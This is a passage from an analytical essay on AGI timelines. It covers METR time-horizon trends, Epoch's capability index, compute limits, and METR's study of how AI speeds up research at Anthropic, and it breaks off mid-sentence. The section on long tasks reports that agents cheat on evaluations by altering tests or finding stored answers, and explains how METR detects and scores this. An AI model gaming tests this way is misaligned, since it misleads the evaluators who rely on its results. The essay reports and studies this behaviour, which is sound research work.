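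Both camps expect benchmark scores to keep rising, so higher scores won't settle the matter. Sarma and colleagues suggest it could be settled by watching whether training runs that cost $10 billion or more produce models that can handle unfamiliar tasks, reason about causes and complete long multi-step problems. Astra has shown much of the first ability, but only within small closed worlds. Long, loosely specified work remains an open problem. The supply of good human text may also run out between 2026 and 2032, which would force developers to rely on text that models generate.

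They also describe a more pessimistic possibility, in which current systems lack some essential ability and cannot invent the design that would provide it. General AI would then have to wait for a human discovery. More compute could not speed up that discovery, and nobody could predict when it would come.

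## Extrapolate the measured trends

If current methods can reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), measured trends give some idea of how soon. The best-known trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. METR measures tasks by how long they take a skilled human, and calls the length of task a model can complete its time horizon. Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially since 2019, and people often extrapolate this trend to predict when AGI will arrive. But the trend covers a narrow kind of work, and its growth rate has changed at least once.

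### How METR measures a time horizon

Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR combined three sets of tasks because no single test was both easy enough for GPT-2 and hard enough for the models of 2025. The easiest set has 66 single-step tasks that each take a software developer 1 to 30 seconds. The hardest, RE-Bench, has machine-learning research problems on which most experts can make some progress in eight hours. The third, HCAST, mostly fills the range between them with software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks.

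To put all the tasks on one scale, METR pays skilled people to do them and times their work. These people have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long (√(1 × 4)). The agent then attempts each task six times.

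Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, to the agent's results against the logarithm of task length. One way to write it is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half whatever β is.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for that model and an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. These imply a β of about 0.58. The curve predicts a 71% chance of success on a one-hour task and 43% on an eight-hour task. It reaches 99% only for tasks of about seven seconds, which helps explain why METR does not publish 99% horizons. METR would need many very short tasks to measure them, and a few broken tasks would distort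 the result.

A horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, and an agent usually finishes much faster. An agent's success rate on individual tasks at its 50% horizon can be well above or below 50%. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon it first measured at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

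METR estimates the doubling time by plotting the logarithm of the horizon against each model's release date and fitting a straight line. Two models are enough for a rough estimate. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a horizon of 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The horizon grew 180-fold, or 7.5 doublings, in about 1,060 days, so it doubled about every 141 days.

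METR (2026) fitted the full data with a revised set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, and found doubling times of 196 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The choice of tasks affects these figures. The older set had given a doubling time of 165 days since 2023. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend steeper although the models had not changed.

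### From a horizon to a date

A 2,000-hour working year averages about 167 hours a month. Going from 12 hours to 167 takes log₂(167/12), or 3.8, doublings. The time needed is that number multiplied by the doubling time. The table applies this calculation to several starting points.

| Starting measurement | Doubling time | Date of a 167-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6: 12 hours at 50% (February 2026) | 89 days | January 2027 |
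| Claude Opus 4.6: 12 hours at 50% | 4 months | May 2027 |
| Claude Opus 4.6: 12 hours at 50% | 196 days | February 2028 |
| Claude Opus 4.6: 5 hours, the low end of METR's interval | 4 months | October 2027 |
| Claude Opus 4.6: 66 hours, the high end | 4 months | July 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra: about 40 hours, presumably at 50% (September 2026) | 3.6 months | April 2027 |
| Claude Mythos Preview: 3 hours 6 minutes at 80% (March 2026) | 4 months | February 2028 |

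The first three rows use the same measurement, so their 13-month spread comes only from the doubling time. A forecaster who fits the whole trend since 2019 assumes that the faster progress since 2024 will not last, while one who uses the 89-day doubling time assumes that it will. Uncertainty about a single model has an even larger effect. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, and the two ends give dates for the month mark that are 15 months apart.

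METR published newer measurements on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The report covers public models and uses tasks much longer than those in the old set, as well as some that call for judgement. Press accounts need to be treated with care. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) repeats The Information's report that Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

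If that is right, we can use it to check the older extrapolations. From Opus 4.6 in February to Astra in September, a doubling every 89 days would have led to 62 hours and one every 196 days to 25 hours. Forty hours is 1.7 doublings in 210 days, or one every four months, so the middle estimate was closest. The check is rough because the tasks changed in between and "about a working week" is a round, third-hand figure.

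Requiring 80% success instead of 50% delays the month mark considerably. On METR's chart, Mythos Preview's 80% horizon is 3 hours 6 minutes, which is 5.75 doublings, or 23 months, short of that mark. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the author and investor Ramez Naam, puts the same horizon at 4 hours, which would bring the date forward by about six weeks. METR finds that 50% and 80% horizons grow at similar rates, so the delay should stay about the same as models improve.

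Errors in the human times have a similar effect. If METR's testers take twice as long on every task as a typical expert would, the true horizons are all half the published ones. The doubling time stays the same, but the trend reaches month-long tasks one doubling time later. An error that grows with task length would also change the doubling time. It would be hard to detect, because most human times in the new suite are estimates, according to Faisal, and few people will spend a month on a timed test task.

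### Why a month-long horizon is not AGI

A model with a 50% horizon of 167 hours fails half of the month-long tasks. With the same β as Opus 4.5, it would have an 80% horizon of about 16 hours and a 99% horizon of just under four minutes. An employer could still get a great deal of value from it on work that is easy to check and redo, but a 50% success rate would be useless in surgery or air traffic control.

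METR lists further reasons why even an eight-hour horizon would not automate all jobs, and they apply equally to a one-month horizon (167 working hours). The human times come from people new to the task, such as a new employee or a freelancer. Someone who has worked on a program for years may finish the same job in a fraction of the time, so a 167-hour horizon may cover a week or less of that person's work. Most real jobs also involve other people and have results that software cannot score.

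The tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR found exponential growth in other fields too, but from very different starting points, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. Suppose horizons in some field double every four months but are 100 times shorter than in software. That field would be 6.6 doublings, or about 27 months, behind. If software reached a one-month horizon in May 2027, this field would reach it in about August 2029.

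The LEAP panel's definition of AGI covers every mainly non-physical occupation, so meeting it depends on progress in the slowest fields. Second Thoughts objected in 2025 that readers took METR's first study as confirmation that AGI would arrive within five years, when the study offered little evidence about AGI and, if anything, weakened the case for the most aggressive forecasts. Progress has since been faster than the original trend, but the objection still holds because the faster trend is still in software.

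A month-long task must also be one coherent piece of work. Solving a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems doesn't count as a 1,000-hour task, since a thousand people could do it in an hour. METR has in mind something like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes another fault that can be understood only by knowing the earlier ones.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, combines many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Averaging the raw percentages wouldn't work, because 60% on a hard test may show more ability than 95% on an easy one, and few models have taken every test. Epoch uses a method that psychologists developed for exams, item response theory. It estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark together, choosing the values that best reproduce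 all the known scores. The expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the benchmark's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, so the zero has no meaning and nobody should read 150 as 15% more intelligence than 130.

Suppose two benchmarks have difficulties of 140 and 160, both with a = 0.2. A model at 150 scores 88% on the first and 12% on the second. A model 14 points better scores 99% and 69%. Progress seems to have almost stopped on the first benchmark and sped up sharply on the second, although the underlying gain is the same. The index was built to remove this distortion.

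Fourteen points is about one year of progress. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, gives Epoch's slope since late 2024 as 14 points a year, against 16.4 on OpenAI's internal version of the index since August 2025. (Anthropic's own index has also risen faster since late 2025, which METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined.)

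Naam reports a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. Fourteen points a year would then mean a doubling every 4.3 months, and 16.4 points a year would mean one every 3.7 months. Both are close to METR's own recent doubling times, but they provide little independent confirmation because the rule comes from models METR had already measured, so it largely converts METR's trend into other units. The rule could also fail beyond the range of those models, where people use it to estimate horizons that METR can't measure.

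### Whether progress has accelerated

A straight line through all the data and a line that bends upwards can look almost the same on a chart but give very different dates. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested for a bend in four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

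Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure. The slowest was a single straight line and the fastest a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. Flexible curves nearly always fit past data better, so Epoch tested the curves on data that had not been used to fit them. It fitted each curve to the scores of early models, predicted the scores of later ones, then added one more model and repeated the process. It judged the curves mainly by their average error over the following six months.

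Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, and WeirdML showed none. A pair of straight lines fit the three best, with one line for models without a reasoning stage and another for models with one. The reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast. But several continuously bending curves fit nearly as well, so Epoch could not settle on a growth rate.

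If reasoning training caused a single break in the trend in 2024, the doubling time since then is the right one to extend. If progress is still accelerating, every date in the table is too late. The more recent four-month figure fits a single break better, because continued acceleration should have produced doubling times well below 89 days by autumn 2026, but the change of tasks makes this comparison uncertain.

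There is also a reason to expect the faster rate to end. When developers began using reinforcement learning on reasoning, it took a small part of their training compute, so they could increase it much faster than their total budget. A company that starts at 1% of its compute can increase that share at most a hundredfold. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the total budget, unless better methods make up the difference.

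Epoch's result covers mainly programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setup that recent training has not focused on. That may explain why Epoch found no acceleration on WeirdML, but Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which makes a change in the trend hard to detect.

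### Too few long tasks, and models that cheat

METR (2026) acknowledged in its February progress report that most of the tasks it used to estimate its original horizons took people eight hours or less. To find the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it completes. Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which is why the upper end of its interval is so high. Lee quotes METR's David Rein stressing that the measurement is "extremely noisy."

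A horizon estimate can be noisy when few tasks are near the model's true horizon. Suppose there are ten such tasks and the model has a 50% chance of passing each. Luck alone typically moves the observed pass rate by 16 percentage points. With β at 0.58, an error of that size moves the estimated horizon by a factor of about three in either direction. If the horizon doubles every four months, that is more than six months of progress. METR now labels measurements above 16 hours on the old task suite unreliable.

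Cheating, such as altering the test or finding the stored answer, causes a different kind of error. METR looks for it with language models and keyword searches, and people then review the suspicious runs, but METR still has to decide how to score them. If an agent solves four of ten long tasks honestly, cheats on three and fails three, its success rate is 40% when cheating counts as failure, 57% when the cheating runs are left out, and 70% when every pass counts. Whether the agent reaches the 50% line therefore depends on the scoring rule. In June 2026, METR got three different horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol depending on how it treated cheating, and it did not consider the figures robust.

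Each of the three scoring rules has a drawback. Counting cheating as failure measures what the model delivers if nobody corrects it, but may underrate what the model could have done if cheating had been impossible. Leaving those runs out assumes the model would have done about as well on those tasks as on the others. Counting every pass rewards the wrong skill and gives the longest horizon.

The ECI is also less informative at the top of the scale. Two years of progress at 14 points a year would take the imaginary model from 150 to 178, with scores of more than 99.9% and 97% on the two benchmarks. A model at 185 would have almost the same scores. Epoch can extend the index only if someone builds harder tests, and the newest models always have the fewest informative scores.

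### Clean tasks and messy work

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that we can learn almost nothing from the horizon about whether AI will replace office workers. He points out that METR's human testers were a small and unrepresentative sample, and he uses METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones. In METR's tasks, a program does all the scoring, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely scarce, and a single mistake seldom ruins the result. METR agrees that its tasks differ from real ones in these ways. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that they scored substantially lower when reviewers judged the whole result than when an automatic check was used.

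Models with longer horizons have generally been more useful to programmers, so "almost nothing" goes too far. But performance on tests still differs greatly from performance at work, and companies have begun to publish figures on the difference. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often coding agents completed the research tasks that its staff gave them. From March to October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

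Using these and similar data from Google DeepMind, Naam calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. His figure for OpenAI is higher than the company's own because he allows for ambiguous assignments and faulty tools. The ECI rule of thumb predicts horizons 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI. He concludes that the famous charts are wrong about the real world and that the gap is growing.

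Part of the 33-fold gap arises because METR times people who are new to a task, while a company's employees already know their own code. Naam himself cites an estimate that this familiarity can make a tenfold difference. A tenfold correction would leave a factor of 3.3, or 1.7 doublings, which is about seven months of progress at the recent rate. If the gap stays the same size, it would therefore only push the forecast dates back.

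His claim about growth is more serious. Fitting the horizon formula to OpenAI's two success rates, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the midpoints of the ranges, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. That is a doubling every five months, only slightly slower than METR's trend. But the same curves put the 80% horizon at about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October. On this reading, agents became much better at long research tasks but hardly more reliable on short ones, whereas in METR's tests both horizons had grown together.

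Two numbers per month can't support a firm conclusion, and the 80% crossing is well outside the range they cover. Staff also tend to hand over harder work as the agents improve, which holds the success rate down, and OpenAI warns that the mix of tasks may have changed. But these are among the few figures that track real work over time, so they deserve at least as much weight as the cleaner benchmark in forecasts of agents that can work unsupervised.

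METR's November tasks show a similar difference between checkable work and judgement. In one task, models designed AI evaluations for METR's researchers to use. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff found none of the designs useful. Models also graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Faisal adds that Opus 5.5 was rated "borderline above the bar" on the design task, while every model from a year earlier had been clearly below the bar. There are too few such tasks to fit a trend, so nobody can yet say when this ability will reach a useful level.

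### Forecasting from compute, chips and power

Before anyone had a good measure of what models could do, forecasters worked from the resources that go into them. The most influential attempt was Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report for the funder Open Philanthropy. She used the brain and evolution as guides to estimate how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI, and when someone could afford that much.

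Cotra's lowest anchor was a human lifetime. If a brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second, it performs about 10^24 in 30 years. Her highest was evolution, the roughly 10^41 operations performed by all the nervous systems in the history of animal life. Of the four in between, one was based on the size of the human genome and three on training a neural network about as powerful as the brain. Those three differed in how long the model would have to act before it learned whether it had succeeded. Cotra weighted the six anchors and combined them with forecasts of better algorithms, cheaper chips and larger budgets, which gave a median date of about 2050.

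In 2022 she moved the median to about 2040, partly because she now thought a model might learn long tasks without practising each one from beginning to end, which made the anchors that require less compute more plausible. She also thought that AI able to automate AI research would be enough to start the transformation. Neither reason depended on a new measurement of the brain. The anchors differ by 17 orders of magnitude, so the forecast depends mostly on how they are weighted, which is a matter of judgement.

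GPT-6 Astra has already passed the lowest anchor. Under the earlier assumptions about its 100,000 chips, a 100-day training run would use about 3.5 × 10^26 operations, around 350 times the figure for a human lifetime. Evidently, the brain either learns much more efficiently than current training does or learns from something the training data lack.

Biological anchors are now of little use for setting a date, but the supply of inputs still shows how long a trend can continue. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that training compute was growing about fourfold a year and that a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations would be feasible by 2030, with electricity as the tightest limit. Chip production would have allowed a run several times larger, though it depends on advanced packaging and high-speed memory that only a few companies can make. New factories take years to build, and chips are also needed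 to run existing models for customers.

If each chip in Astra's run needs 1.5 kilowatts including cooling, the whole run draws 150 megawatts. If compute per run then grows fourfold a year and the energy efficiency of chips doubles every two years, a run of the same length would need about 650 megawatts by February 2028, the latest date in the table. Power therefore does not rule out a month-long horizon by then. By September 2030 the run would need 9.6 gigawatts, about the output of ten large nuclear reactors. Epoch expected single sites of only 1 to 5 gigawatts by that year, so a developer would have to spread the run over several sites, train for longer or accept slower growth.

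A limit on compute would slow the trend without stopping it, because algorithms also improve. Epoch has estimated that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result about threefold a year. Combined with fourfold annual growth in hardware, this makes effective compute grow twelvefold a year. If horizons grow in step with effective compute and the hardware stops growing, progress falls to log 3 / log 12, or 44%, of its former rate, and a doubling time of four months becomes nine. The doubling time could be longer still, since researchers need large amounts of compute to test new algorithms.

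## Estimate how much AI speeds up AI research

The dates in the last section came from extending past trends, and people did most of the research behind those trends. AI now does a growing share of the research. If that speeds it up, better models arrive sooner and speed it up again, and those dates are too late. The extreme form of this loop is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors with little or no human help. Until recently, outsiders had only the AI companies' own accounts of how strong the loop was. In November 2026, METR published a study of the loop based on Anthropic's internal data.

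### What decides whether the loop grows or fades

A simple model of research has three ingredients: labour, compute for experiments, and the difficulty of finding the next improvement. One way to write it is

speed = L^a × C^(1−a) / D

where L is the amount of research labour from people and AI together, C is the compute available for experiments, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that describes how much labour matters compared with experiments. D is the difficulty of the next improvement. It rises over time because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, which economists call diminishing returns.

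Suppose AI does all the research and the company buys no new chips. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can do twice as much research, so L doubles and L^a grows by a factor of 2^a. The loop speeds up if 2^a is larger than the factor by which D grows, and slows down if it is smaller. The table assumes that the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months.

| Value of a | Increase in difficulty per doubling | Months for each of the first four doublings |
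|---|---|---|
| 1 (experiments need no compute) | 1.6 times | 12, 9.6, 7.7, 6.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 times | 12, 13.6, 15.4, 17.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 times | 12, 10.2, 8.6, 7.3 |

If a is 1, the formula predicts infinitely many doublings within 60 months, so some limit it leaves out would have to take effect. If a is 0.5 and the difficulty is the same, progress slows down even though AI does all the research. Nobody knows a or the difficulty well, which is why informed people can disagree sharply about whether an "intelligence explosion" is possible.

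Today's loop is weaker than any of these examples, because people still do much of the research and better software doesn't double their working hours. AI could also raise the pace of research once without raising it further. So evidence that AI is speeding up research now doesn't yet show that the speed-up will keep growing.

### Why faster staff do not mean equally fast progress

Suppose AI makes 80% of a researcher's work ten times faster and leaves the other 20% unchanged. A project that used to take 100 days now takes 8 + 20 = 28 days, which is about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did the 80% instantly, the project would still take 20 days, so the speedup can't exceed five times.

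Faster researchers still have to share the same chips. If a is 0.5, quadrupling research labour only doubles the speed of software progress. Some progress also comes from larger training runs, which depend on how many chips a company can buy. At the growth rates in the last section, better algorithms supply about 44% of the yearly growth in effective compute and hardware supplies the other 56%. A fourfold increase in labour would therefore make overall progress 0.56 + 0.44 × 2 = 1.44 times as fast.

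This calculation helps interpret AI companies' internal figures. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. It called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", since lines of code measure quantity and not quality. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate what the figure implies for research as a whole. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and found that under all the standard economic models, coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's total output. Others at METR disagree with him, and he notes that Claude checked the mathematics but no other human did.

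Anthropic's staff have estimated much larger gains for themselves. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. The next table converts these labour gains into overall progress, using the same assumptions as before.

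| Gain in research labour | Speed of software progress | Speed of overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times (Kwa's lower bound) | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 6 times (staff polls, Mythos 5) | 2.4 times | 1.6 times |
| 12 times (staff polls, latest internal model) | 3.5 times | 2.1 times |

So a twelvefold gain for each researcher could still only double the company's pace. The result is sensitive to a. If a is 0.3, the same gain multiplies the company's pace by 1.5.

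The polls deserve little weight. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered them very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and because a gain for one person is not a gain for the whole company. In a review in May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey about AI use. It objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and their framing, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions.

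Anthropic also estimates that the share of its research that Claude leads under human supervision rose from almost nothing early in 2026 to about a quarter in August. If Claude did that quarter instantly and the rest went at the old speed, research labour would be only 1.33 times as productive. A large acceleration would therefore have to come mainly from people using AI as an assistant on the rest of the work, and Anthropic's staff told METR that this is what happens.

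OpenAI publishes success rates instead, such as its agents' 46% in October on research tasks of two to four hours. To estimate the time saved, suppose an employee spends half an hour checking the result of a three-hour task and redoes it from scratch if the agent has failed. The average time falls from 3 hours to 0.5 + 0.54 × 3, or 2.1 hours, a 1.4-times speedup on that task. The speedup would be larger if a failed attempt were partly usable, and smaller if checking took longer. OpenAI says it is making strong progress toward an AI researcher by March 2028, but none of these company figures directly measures how much faster the models themselves are improving.

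### METR's study of Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data to find out whether the company's models were improving faster than before and how much of any acceleration was due to AI. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

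METR's list of what it could see, reproduced in the newsletter thezvi, includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of how efficiently training used compute and data, headcount, spending on AI agents, and internal documents about research that Claude had done by itself. METR also held about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive, and the interviews excluded some topics.

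The central measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Anthropic's technical document for its model Haiku 5.5 had given an acceleration of 1.7 times. METR's figure is higher because METR added data from three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October 2026.

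METR then combined the index with everything else it had seen. Most of the staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate from March 2024 to October 2025. They said they would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times that rate. Press accounts give several ranges for METR's result, mostly because they quote different calculations.

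| Figure | What it describes |
|---|---|
| 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) | Growth of Anthropic's index since October 2025 compared with before, with the statistical uncertainty |
| 1.1 to 2.9 times | How far that estimate moves when METR changes its method of analysis |
| 1.4 times | The estimate when METR includes models from all developers |
| About 2 times (1.3 to 3) | The overall judgement of METR's staff on Anthropic's progress |
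| About 80% | METR's guess at how much of the current acceleration is due to AI |

The range to quote for the overall conclusion is 1.3 to 3. It is a judgement, although thezvi labels it a confidence interval.

A result near 2 was unexpected under the model of research above. METR had reasoned that a clear acceleration would be surprising because returns diminish and progress depends on growth in compute. For one to occur, some other input would have to grow remarkably fast. This reasoning appears in a German translation of METR's summary, *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* (uncutnews.ch).

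METR is confident that Anthropic did not simply increase its training compute faster than before. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, an account of the study for 80,000 Hours, Rodriguez writes that more hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it has lasted. That leaves AI as the most likely main cause. Anthropic's researchers also described large gains in their own areas, such as having Claude try ten ideas at once to see which worked.

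The timing also fits, since progress sped up in October 2025, around when Claude became able to program for hours without help. But METR thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in that acceleration. If so, the timing is only weak evidence that AI caused it. Stronger evidence would have to be about 2026, and most of what METR found informative is not public.

METR also looked for anything that might stop further progress within 12 months, including a shortage of new algorithms, data, or compute for training and experiments. It found no significant bottleneck and no strongly diminishing returns. In the model, this means the difficulty D did not seem to be rising fast enough to cancel out the extra labour. METR has little confidence in this finding, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more detailed information.

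### What the redactions leave out

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before publication. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions freely and disclose whether they depended on the removed material. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

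Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster, which would make the risks worse. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

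McCandlish's concern about a roadmap is reasonable, but it doesn't make the conclusion any easier to verify. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) complains that the public received the conclusion without the evidence. He also compares the version of the report that Anthropic published in August with the private version. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2.

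METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR's verdict that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". Both 1.97 and METR's later figure of 1.9 are consistent with "less than two", but the wording mattered because Anthropic's safety policy attaches consequences to a doubling. By September, Anthropic was estimating a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the technical document for Opus 5.5.

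### Which objections survive

The philosopher Toby Ord reads the published scores differently. The Mythos model came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. In the example of the index that used to rise 10 points a year, suppose 5 of the past year's 19 points came from that jump. The underlying growth would then be 14 points, or 1.4 times the old rate, which is the figure Ord reaches.

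METR's finding on compute addresses only part of this. A company's compute can grow at a steady average rate but reach its models in large steps, and a short period that contains a step will look like an acceleration. The three unreleased models are better evidence. According to thezvi, a single jump at Mythos could explain the public models, but the unreleased ones show that fast growth continued afterwards. Three models trained within a few months of each other can't rule out a single jump, but they make it less likely. If Ord is right, the next few models should score below the steeper line.

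Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, points out that the test scores were the main evidence Anthropic left unredacted, not METR's main reason for its conclusion. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. This is a good reason not to adopt 1.4 as the best estimate just because the public data are consistent with it. But it can't persuade anyone who doubts METR's judgement, because nobody outside can examine that evidence.

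METR's estimate is lower, at 1.4, when it includes models from all developers and not just Anthropic's. METR offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. Rodriguez suggests that Anthropic may also have been catching up with its rivals. A company that is catching up can double its own pace while the best model in the world improves only a little faster than before. The 1.4 estimate may therefore be more relevant for predicting when any company will build AGI. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked part of METR's result with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but said he came away convinced.

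The strongest remaining objection concerns the kind of work the index measures. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR acknowledges the acceleration might be limited to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. Ramez Naam's comparison of benchmarks with real assignments at OpenAI and Google DeepMind suggests the same limit, and nothing METR published refutes it. A company could double its progress on programming tests while its agents improved much more slowly at deciding which research project was worth starting.

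The index could also understate progress. METR notes that scores in mathematics have not accelerated much, even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. It also saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen further. Overall, it is hard to argue from the evidence that AI has no effect on the pace of research at Anthropic, but the effect could still be well below a doubling, especially on untidy work and across the industry as a whole.

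### From METR's estimate to a forecast

To forecast what AI will do to research, one needs the part of the acceleration that AI causes. METR's index growth of 1.9 times is an increase of 0.9 over the old rate. If AI causes 80% of that increase, the AI-attributable acceleration is

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72

or about 1.7 times. The AI Futures Project also arrives at 1.7 from METR's study. (This happens to equal the figure in the Haiku 5.5 document, but that one included every cause of faster progress.) Other plausible inputs change the result a good deal. Ord's 1.4 with the same AI share gives 1.3. If AI caused only half of METR's 0.9, the result would be 1.45, and METR's upper value of 3 gives 2.6.

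The project considers a 1.7-fold speedup in progress very large. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) stress that speeding up progress by 1.7 times is much harder than making employees 1.7 times as productive. Under the assumptions used for the staff polls above, such a speedup would require a nearly sevenfold increase in research labour. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model-based forecast had put the chance of a speedup this large by November below 4%.

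The update changed the group's forecasts considerably. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose timelines were the shortest, had previously given a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) before 2029. All the forecasters now think a SAR will probably arrive in 2027, a date they estimated using several methods. They put the chance of Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which could automate all office work, at 35–65% before 2028.

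| Method | What it extends | SAR date |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | AI's improving ability to choose and interpret experiments, at the recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | The self-reported productivity of staff, assuming exponential growth | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | The share of research tasks at each level of automation at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per index point | How much more each ECI point adds to research productivity | July or December 2027 |
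| Tom Davidson's simple model | A loop in which better software alone produces still better software | During 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Simulated futures that match METR's estimate for November 2026 | February 2027 |

The last and most complicated method uses the AI Futures Model, which simulates many possible futures with different assumptions about how quickly AI improves at research and how much automation speeds up progress. The forecasters kept only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026, and half of those reached SAR by February 2027. When they also required a speedup of 1.2 in May, the dates moved later.

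Filtering like this treats 1.7 as a known fact, although METR was much less certain. A rough calculation shows how much that can matter. Suppose a forecaster begins with a 4% chance that the acceleration is at least 1.7. Suppose also that METR would report a doubling 80% of the time if the acceleration were that large, and 10% of the time if it were smaller. After reading the report, the forecaster should give the large acceleration a probability of

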